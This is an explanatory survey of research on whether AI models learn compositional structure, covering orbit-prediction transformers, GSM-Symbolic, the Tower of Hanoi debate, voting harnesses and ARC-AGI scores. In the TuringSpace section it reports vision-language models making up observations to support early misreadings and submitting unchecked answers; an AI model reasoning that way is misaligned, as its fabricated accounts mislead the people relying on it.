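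Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² under Newton's law, where the *m*'s are the masses and *r* is the distance. Its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

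For Othello, they used a more general test. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that thinks in boards (in effect) should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels when the boards differ. The first score is

P(same label | same board),

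and the second is

1 − P(same label | different boards),

both averaged over many random labellings. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that had never seen Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped at all on this measure.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result often had wrong discs on it but exactly the right set of legal moves. That is a sensible shortcut for a network previously trained only to predict legal moves. Even if the board can be read from the vectors and affects the predicted moves, as the earlier probes and edits showed, the network may not use it when learning something new.

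*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with planets to details of the experimental set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. After training, the best linear readout of a planet's position had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

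The transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did, when Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. It could predict the next position in both cases, but the short window prevented it from fitting a curve to the whole orbit.

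Liu and colleagues built in no law of gravity, so their network still satisfies the unaided reading of the question. But they chose the short window knowing that Newton's equations need only the last two positions. In a field where the laws are unknown, a designer would not know which restriction to impose. The result therefore supports Battaglia and colleagues' mixture of learning and well-chosen bias more than the hope that accurate prediction will produce the right model by itself.

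### Structured encodings without compositional generalisation

McCoy and colleagues' findings appear to contradict those of Kim and Linzen, whose networks often failed when "hedgehog" appeared as an object after appearing only as a subject in training. If networks encode sentences as sums of fillers bound to roles, "hedgehog" as an object should be just another term in the sum.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form compositional encodings only for the combinations in their training data. Their example is word2vec, an early system that learned a vector for each word from the text around it. Researchers found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". This pattern comes entirely from training, because word2vec is a lookup table and nothing in its design makes related words have related vectors. If "queen" were missing from the text,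 its vector would never move to the place the arithmetic predicts, even though the system would still have compositional encodings for the words it had learned.

This is a thought experiment about a very simple system, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether it applies to transformers. Their results on pairings hidden from DISCOVER don't settle the question, because the networks had trained on those pairings. A direct test would be to train a network without a pairing, then check whether its vector for that pairing is where the formula predicts. If it is, and the network's answer is still wrong, the problem must lie in the later layers that use the vector.

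Something similar may happen in language models. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested twelve models with between 2 and 14 billion weights on adjective-noun phrases. A red car is a red vehicle, for instance, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Probes of the models' vectors did better than chance throughout, with little difference between versions, but the models' answers varied widely. On a test of whether adding an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.

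Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional information but fail to use it consistently, though they acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the two. Some of the models may simply have given the same answer every time, in which case their scores would be weak evidence of how they combine meanings. Three models got exactly 78.49 on the test just mentioned, and five got exactly 33.33 on the one with cars and elephants. A model would get 33.33 on an evenly balanced yes-or-no test by always giving the same answer.

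Li and Webb's puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers measured both the encoding and the generalisation. In some training sets, some or all words appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could rely on learning each word's role. As the share of such words rose from zero to 100%, accuracy on ordinary tests stayed close to perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing. When the researchers then swapped the two groups of words, networks trained on only 100 words, each tied to one role, failed, although the pattern had not changed. Networks trained on a much larger vocabulary passed, even when every word had appeared in only one role.

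## Tests of finished models with altered, longer and visual problems

Researchers can test a finished model without seeing its weights or training data. They change something in a problem that should not matter and see whether the answers get worse. A model that has learned the structure of a school arithmetic problem should solve it equally well whether the shopper is named Liam or Oliver, and whether he buys 10 notebooks or 14. It should also ignore irrelevant sentences and treat a problem with an extra step as a longer problem of the same kind.

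If accuracy falls anyway, the model may have been relying on resemblance to familiar problems, or it may have the right structure but make mistakes in applying it. Most of the arguments about these tests are over which explanation is correct.

### School problems with changed details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on altered questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question exam.

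They also made the problems longer. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. An added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18.

The last change added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

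| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

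Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally. The evidence for this varies a lot from column to column.

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered scores only slightly, and researchers disagree about whether the drops are real. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, although it rests on only 100 questions. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that allows for chance in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions.

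The scores also varied between the 50 versions of the exam, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points for Gemma 2. The standard deviation would be zero if the model always solved some templates and always failed the others, and √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points, if it had an independent 79.1% chance of getting each question right. Gemma's was in between, so it must have solved many templates with some numbers and failed them with others. That is odd for a solver that has learned the structure of the problems, unless it applies what it learned unreliably.

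The small models did much worse when problems had extra clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to fix this by training the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It got slightly better at those problems but worse at problems with two extra clauses, and they concluded that more training data would not improve reasoning. Their own table is evidence against generalizing that conclusion, because o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write long reasoning before answering, did about as well with two extra clauses as without them.

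Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered every model's accuracy, which is the strongest evidence in the paper. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies and mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. The model had the right numbers but gave the 10% the wrong role, which is a failure of binding.

School problems nearly always use every number they mention, so the models may have been following a sensible convention when they assumed the small kiwis mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly tested this explanation by including in the prompt eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant sentence. The examples showed exactly which numbers to use, yet several models did no better. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a great deal, which is hard to explain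 if the problem is simply a lack of reasoning ability.

By the time the paper appeared, the strongest models of 2024 could largely handle two of the three alterations, but the best of them still lost nearly one answer in five when the irrelevant sentence was added.

### Longer problems and the Tower of Hanoi

Critics had a more general argument about length. *Faith and Fate* (2023) represented tasks as graphs, with a node for each intermediate result. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, it found that models tended to be right when the pieces of a problem's graph were common in the training data, which suggests that they matched familiar pieces instead of working through the steps. Critics also argued that errors multiply as outputs get longer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and cannot correct itself, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability p^T. For 10,000 tokens,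 that is 37% when *p* is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when *p* is 0.999.

In June 2025 a group at Apple, including several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed test of this kind. They studied reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used puzzles because puzzles can be made larger without changing the rules, and a simple program can check every move.

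| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a line with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one piece of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs and two seats |
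| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The count for the Tower of Hanoi follows from its solution. To move *n* disks, you move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. Each new disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023.

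Shojaee and colleagues had each model attempt each puzzle size 25 times, and compared models that reason at length with versions that answer more directly. On the smallest puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to around zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

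Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, though they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Success depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river crossing, typically by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few in training. If so, this supports the explanation based on familiarity.

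The sharp drop in accuracy as disks are added is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small, constant error rate could produce it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves. If its errors were independent, that success rate would correspond to an error on only 0.67% of moves. The same error rate would give 81% success with five disks and 0.1% with ten, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

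But the error rate per move varied with the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve, although the early moves follow the same simple rule in both cases. Random token choice did not cause the errors either, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed one disk earlier when Shojaee and colleagues made it always choose its most likely next token.

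Gary Marcus thought the result supported what he had argued for decades. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he scoffed at the idea that systems unable to handle eight disks would solve physics.

### The replies to Apple

The most widely circulated reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), began partly as a joke. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the model was at first listed as lead author. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that he had meant the paper as "obvious satire" and realised too late that readers took it for ordinary research.

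It also contained errors, some of which the corrected version describes. The original assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, they would run out of space at six to eight disks, where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that the models don't rewrite the list. The original also gave the length of a move as five tokens, but its formulas used ten.

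A joke with mistakes in it can still raise good objections, and three of them deserve separate answers.

Take the limit on output first. At ten tokens per move, these are the lengths of the final answers:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks, but not eight. Lawsen conceded this in the corrected version and argued that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may happen with long lists, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, and a choice to stop early would not explain an illegal move.

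*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. This kept each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, the pair had trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, so the failure was in planning rather than execution.

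The objection about the river-crossing puzzle was correct. With three seats in the boat, no solution exists for more than five pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving those cases. They later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and replied that models were already mostly failing at three pairs.

That reply held for the models they had tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro soon solved the three-pair version easily. It also solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time. Every actor is then always with the right agent, and the crossing takes 197 trips. Size by itself wasn't the obstacle, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats, where far fewer sequences work.

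The last objection was that models can write a program that solves the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are so well known that models have probably seen them in training. They added that if a student uses software on an exam meant to test integration by hand, the teacher learns nothing about whether the student can integrate.

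The program contains a variable for the number of disks and calls itself on a smaller tower, so the model can at least produce the general rule in explicit form. But the program is famous, so producing it is weak evidence that the model worked it out itself. Running the program also takes an interpreter, a symbolic system built by people, so a model that depends on one satisfies the behavioural reading more clearly than the unaided reading.

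### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

The achievement depended on a harness, ordinary software that called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The harness put that position in the next prompt, so no prompt included the long history of the puzzle.

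For each move, the harness collected several independent answers and accepted the first one to lead every rival by three votes. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for short ones.

Suppose that each call is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

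1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing without an error. With one error in a thousand calls, the results are:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| One vote | About 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| Two votes | 35% |
| Three votes | 99.9% |

Voting thus makes a model almost certain to complete a task it would otherwise certainly fail. This works only because the task is split into small pieces. Two attempts usually agree on a single move but often differ somewhere over a thousand moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues showed that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each piece.

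The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen positions twice, no position produced an error both times. The assumption did not hold perfectly in the full run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting.

This result counters the claim that language models cannot carry out long procedures, but people supplied much of the solution. They wrote the strategy into every prompt, although it was the one that models most often suggest themselves. They also decided what counts as a step and what information each call should receive. Success seems to require both the strategy and fresh positions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave their model fresh positions, with prompts that explained the rules but not the strategy, and it failed at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues supplied the strategy without fresh positions, which also failed.

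The error rate per move stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. This side result is the most interesting measurement for the question of structure, because it is what we should see if the system applies one rule to whatever disks are there. If it were instead matching new positions to similar ones in its training data, it should get worse as the positions become less familiar, and positions with 20 disks must be very rare in any text.

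Long answers must then be hard partly because the text keeps growing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the knowledge and the plan that a task required and measured only whether they could carry it out. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. This suggests that p^T is too simple, since it assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, because of compounding, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly extends the length of task a model can finish.

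### Errors that voting cannot fix

A retest in March 2026 showed the limits of the method. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and had them make one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each step wrong in at most 8% of attempts, which voting can correct.

The million-move success depended on a puzzle with no moves that the models usually got wrong. In Checkers Jumping, the models were almost always right on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. On those moves the wrong answer usually wins the vote, and adding votes makes that more likely. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour and 16% with 12, although the larger puzzle takes only 168 moves.

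In nearly all the errors on the hard moves, the model chose the right move but wrote the new board wrongly, leaving a red piece out of a long row of red pieces or adding a piece to a row of blue ones. The prompt used R for every red piece and B for every blue one, whereas the disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered, so the model can tell them apart. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the pieces or the squares, but did not test this.

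Different models had trouble with different moves, so the moves were not hard in themselves. Accuracy also depended on the starting point. With 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right about half the time when the request began at that move, but every time when it began two or three moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé used this effect in a new harness. Whenever independent answers disagree, the harness has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on the overlapping predictions.

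| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Model | Solved with the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 168 | o4-mini | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | o4-mini | 76% |
| 16 | 288 | GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | GPT-5.2 | 80% |

The improvement took a lot of computation. The runs in the last row used about 43.5 million tokens per puzzle, or 135,000 per move, while a short program solves the same puzzle instantly. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might have done better with more reasoning per call.

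Researchers on both sides of the argument about Apple's paper often separate execution from reasoning, much as linguists have long separated knowing a grammatical rule from applying it. Speakers who know a rule still lose track of long sentences, and nobody concludes that they lack the rule. Similarly, a model that makes a mistake at move 40 may have the right rule but apply it unreliably. The steady error rate on the Tower of Hanoi supports this view.

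The checkers errors do not fit this explanation so well. The model seems to have the rule for moving pieces, but its encoding of the board doesn't reliably distinguish a row of twelve identical pieces from a row of eleven. Structured representations are meant to keep parts distinct, so an execution error can also be a representational one, and only the particular mistakes show whether it is. Labels might prevent this error, since a person copying a long row of identical letters would probably want to number them too.

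In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses the replies to Apple as weak and argues that Apple's paper has been vindicated, partly by a 2026 study in which robots also attempted the Tower of Hanoi. His narrower claim, that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms, still looks right for puzzles like these. The broader claim, that they break down altogether on longer versions, looks right only if it excludes help from a harness.

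### Binding colours to shapes

Models fail much sooner when pictures contain identical or similar objects. In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues found that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could describe complicated photographs but often failed to count a few simple shapes. The researchers proposed that both results were due to binding.

Finding a red circle among green circles and red squares requires registering which colour goes with which shape, because other objects share the target's colour or its shape. The models got worse at such searches as the number of objects increased. They counted more accurately when the objects differed in colour and shape, much as numbered disks seem to be easier than identical checkers. People make similar mistakes when they see a picture for only an instant, and avoid them by attending to one object at a time.

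The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes a case that may have the same cause. GPT-4 Turbo read a clock showing 5:45 as 9:00. The minute hand points to the 9 at 5:45, so the model may have located that hand correctly but mistaken it for the hour hand. Most models in the same test could draw a clock face with its numbers but could not set the hands to ten past nine.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Li, Salehi and colleagues, whose probes could usually detect whether two patches of an image belonged to the same object. But a vision network can contain this information and a language model can still fail to use it correctly when describing several objects at once. The clock and crowded search tasks are also harder than deciding whether two patches belong together, because they require several bindings at once.

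### Whether video models learn physical rules

A video generator could produce a convincing film of a bouncing ball by applying a rule about motion or by drawing on a similar film in its training data. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested which of these explanations holds, using simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to exactly known laws.

The generators predicted motion very accurately when the speeds and sizes were within the range they had trained on. Outside that range they failed, and using larger models and more training videos did not fix this. Their results on new combinations of familiar objects improved as the training videos covered more combinations, which matches what Redhardt, Uselis and their colleagues found in smaller networks.

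Kang and colleagues then tested which features most influenced what the models copied when a new scene resembled several old ones. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. If all the squares in training were one colour and all the balls another, a square in the balls' colour tended to turn into a ball. A model that encoded colour and shape separately should not change an object's shape to match its colour. The researchers concluded that the models generalised from the closest case they had seen and had not learned the physical rule.

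These generators were modest in size, built for the experiment and trained on narrow data, and Liu and colleagues' later work on planets shows how much such results can depend on the set-up. So Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can generate accurate video without learning the rule, but not whether another training method would lead it to learn the rule.

### Reasoning from a wrong picture

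Written reasoning removed many of the failures on text problems, but *TuringSpace* (November 2026) suggests that it often doesn't do the same for pictures, where it might be expected to help by letting a model check one object at a time. The paper uses interactive CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to try to tell people from programs, and examines the complete reasoning of open-weight models whose reasoning is among the longest.

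When models misinterpreted the picture, they usually did so early and did not correct the mistake. In 68% of the attempts studied, the mistake appeared within the first two steps, by which point the typical attempt had produced only 18% of its reasoning. The rest of the reasoning built on the mistake. Models tended to invent evidence for the misinterpretation, especially when their reasoning had also reached a correct alternative.

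Models made up observations more often when their reasoning was longer. When the researchers divided each model's attempts into four groups by length, made-up observations occurred in 58% of the shortest attempts and 85% of the longest. The share of attempts in which the model submitted an answer without checking it rose from 36% to 74%. Harder puzzles probably cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so longer reasoning may not itself cause the errors, but it mostly failed to correct them.

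This weakness differs from the errors on the Tower of Hanoi, where the harness supplied an exact position before every move and voting among several answers could correct a mistake in one. In a visual puzzle, the model has to produce its own description of the position. If that description assigns the wrong colour or place to an object, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is valid.

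## Scores over time and the speed of improvement

The mistakes with kiwis, disks and checkers were made by particular models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. To measure how fast such mistakes disappear, researchers need a test they can repeat on each new generation of models, with problems that combine rules in ways the models have not seen. The longest-running test of this kind is ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet first published in 2019.

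### An ARC-AGI puzzle

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this small example, numbers stand for colours and 0 is the empty background.

| Row | First input | First output | Second input | Second output | Test input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
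| Top | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 6 | 0 0 0 |
| Middle | 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 | 3 0 5 | 2 0 0 | 2 7 0 | 8 0 0 | 8 0 6 |

The coloured cells fall until something stops them. But both demonstrations fit another rule equally well, which is to write each column's topmost colour in its bottom row and delete the rest. On the test input, that rule puts the 4 where the 8 was. Neither demonstration shows one cell landing on another, so the solver has to assume that objects are solid, which Lake and colleagues listed as one of the things infants expect.

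Real puzzles are larger, with grids of up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. They typically include three demonstrations, and the solver gets two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how many it already has, so he tried to make memorisation useless. Every puzzle follows a different rule and comes with only a few examples, too few for ordinary training, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret. Solving the puzzles requires no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

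ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made each puzzle combine more rules. In the falling example, a coloured cell in one corner might show which side of the grid things fall towards, so the solver has to interpret that cell before applying the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.

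The third version replaced the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning. Later levels combine things the player learned in earlier ones. If a fairly efficient person finishes a level in *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model scores

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. The testers stop a model that has used five times the human number.

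### From zero to near-perfect

Progress on the first version was slow for years. Chollet said in December 2024 that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reports that o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% by December. Most of the later scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*. "Standard" and "adapted" refer to two harnesses for the games.

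| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By March | 93.0% | 68.8% | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
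| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% for Fable comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable scored 81.2% in the foundation's December results.

The drop in scores from the first version to the second is the most direct measure of composition here, because the two versions share a format and differ mainly in how many rules interact. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, calls this drop a "compositional cliff". Opus 4.6 scored 24 percentage points lower on the second version than on the first. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored less than three points lower.

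The survey also found that the cliff remained severe for entries in the foundation's competition, which have to run on limited hardware. It inferred that the progress came as much from spending on computation as from better designs. The best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, so the cliff did not last much longer for cheap systems than for expensive ones. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, their system used open-source AI and had no internet connection.

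The competition's main prize required 85%, which is a convenient mark for near-saturation.

| Version | Launch | First known score of at least 85% | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 89.2%, by June 2026 | Under 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | Just over 5 months |
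| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 8 months |

Scores barely rose for much of the first interval, so improvement has not accelerated as steadily as these intervals make it appear. Language models went from 5% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 within 2024, while the slower climb from 3% to 89% on ARC-AGI-2 took about 13 months. On the standard version of the games, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, had called the 7.8% both scandalously low, because people reliably score above 90%, and scandalously high, because the previous OpenAI model had scored only 0.43%. He guessed from the trend that the test would be saturated by the end of the year.

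Squaring the efficiency makes scores rise more steeply than a count of finished levels would, but it probably isn't the main reason for the steep rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has figured out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

Three intervals are also a poor basis for predicting a fourth. The foundation builds each version around things that current models cannot do, so every series of scores starts near zero. How long a series lasts depends on which weakness the designers chose.

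### What produced the gains

Making models bigger did little by itself to raise scores. GPT-4.5 was much larger than its predecessors but reached only about 10% on the first version, The Decoder reports. In March 2026, the foundation found that language models still did poorly on those puzzles if they answered without reasoning first.

Scores jumped when developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The difference between GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 75.7% overstates the effect of this training, because OpenAI had also trained the version of o3 tested on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

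More computation while solving a puzzle helps too. Using 172 times as much cut o3's error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. Chollet and colleagues call the general method a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a rule, checks it on the demonstrations, and revises it. The company Poetiq built a harness that does this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, raising the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Another version of the loop, test-time training, adjusts the network's weights on the demonstrations of the puzzle being solved. It produced the best competition entries of 2024 and 2025.

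Training on similar puzzles could also defeat the purpose of the test. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After a few million of these, most secret puzzles will be close to something the model has practised. In the online forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, wjfox and funkervogt quote a press article in which Chollet calls this "preemptive brute forcing" and estimates that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on it in 2025.

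The foundation's published evidence comes from Gemini 3. In its reasoning on one puzzle, the model called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. This is the correct ARC code, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model's training data clearly included ARC material. However, the public puzzles had been on the web since 2019, so any model trained on web text might have picked up the code. The evidence does not show how much of the score came from practice.

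ARC-AGI-3 was a response to this problem. Its 25 public games are easier than its 110 private ones and were designed to have different mechanics, so practice on the public games helps less. A company could still generate thousands of unfamiliar games and train on those, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic did so.

The harness matters most on the games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes all of Astra's near-perfect score to the harness. ARC Prize's measurements give a better division of credit between harness and model. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

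| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

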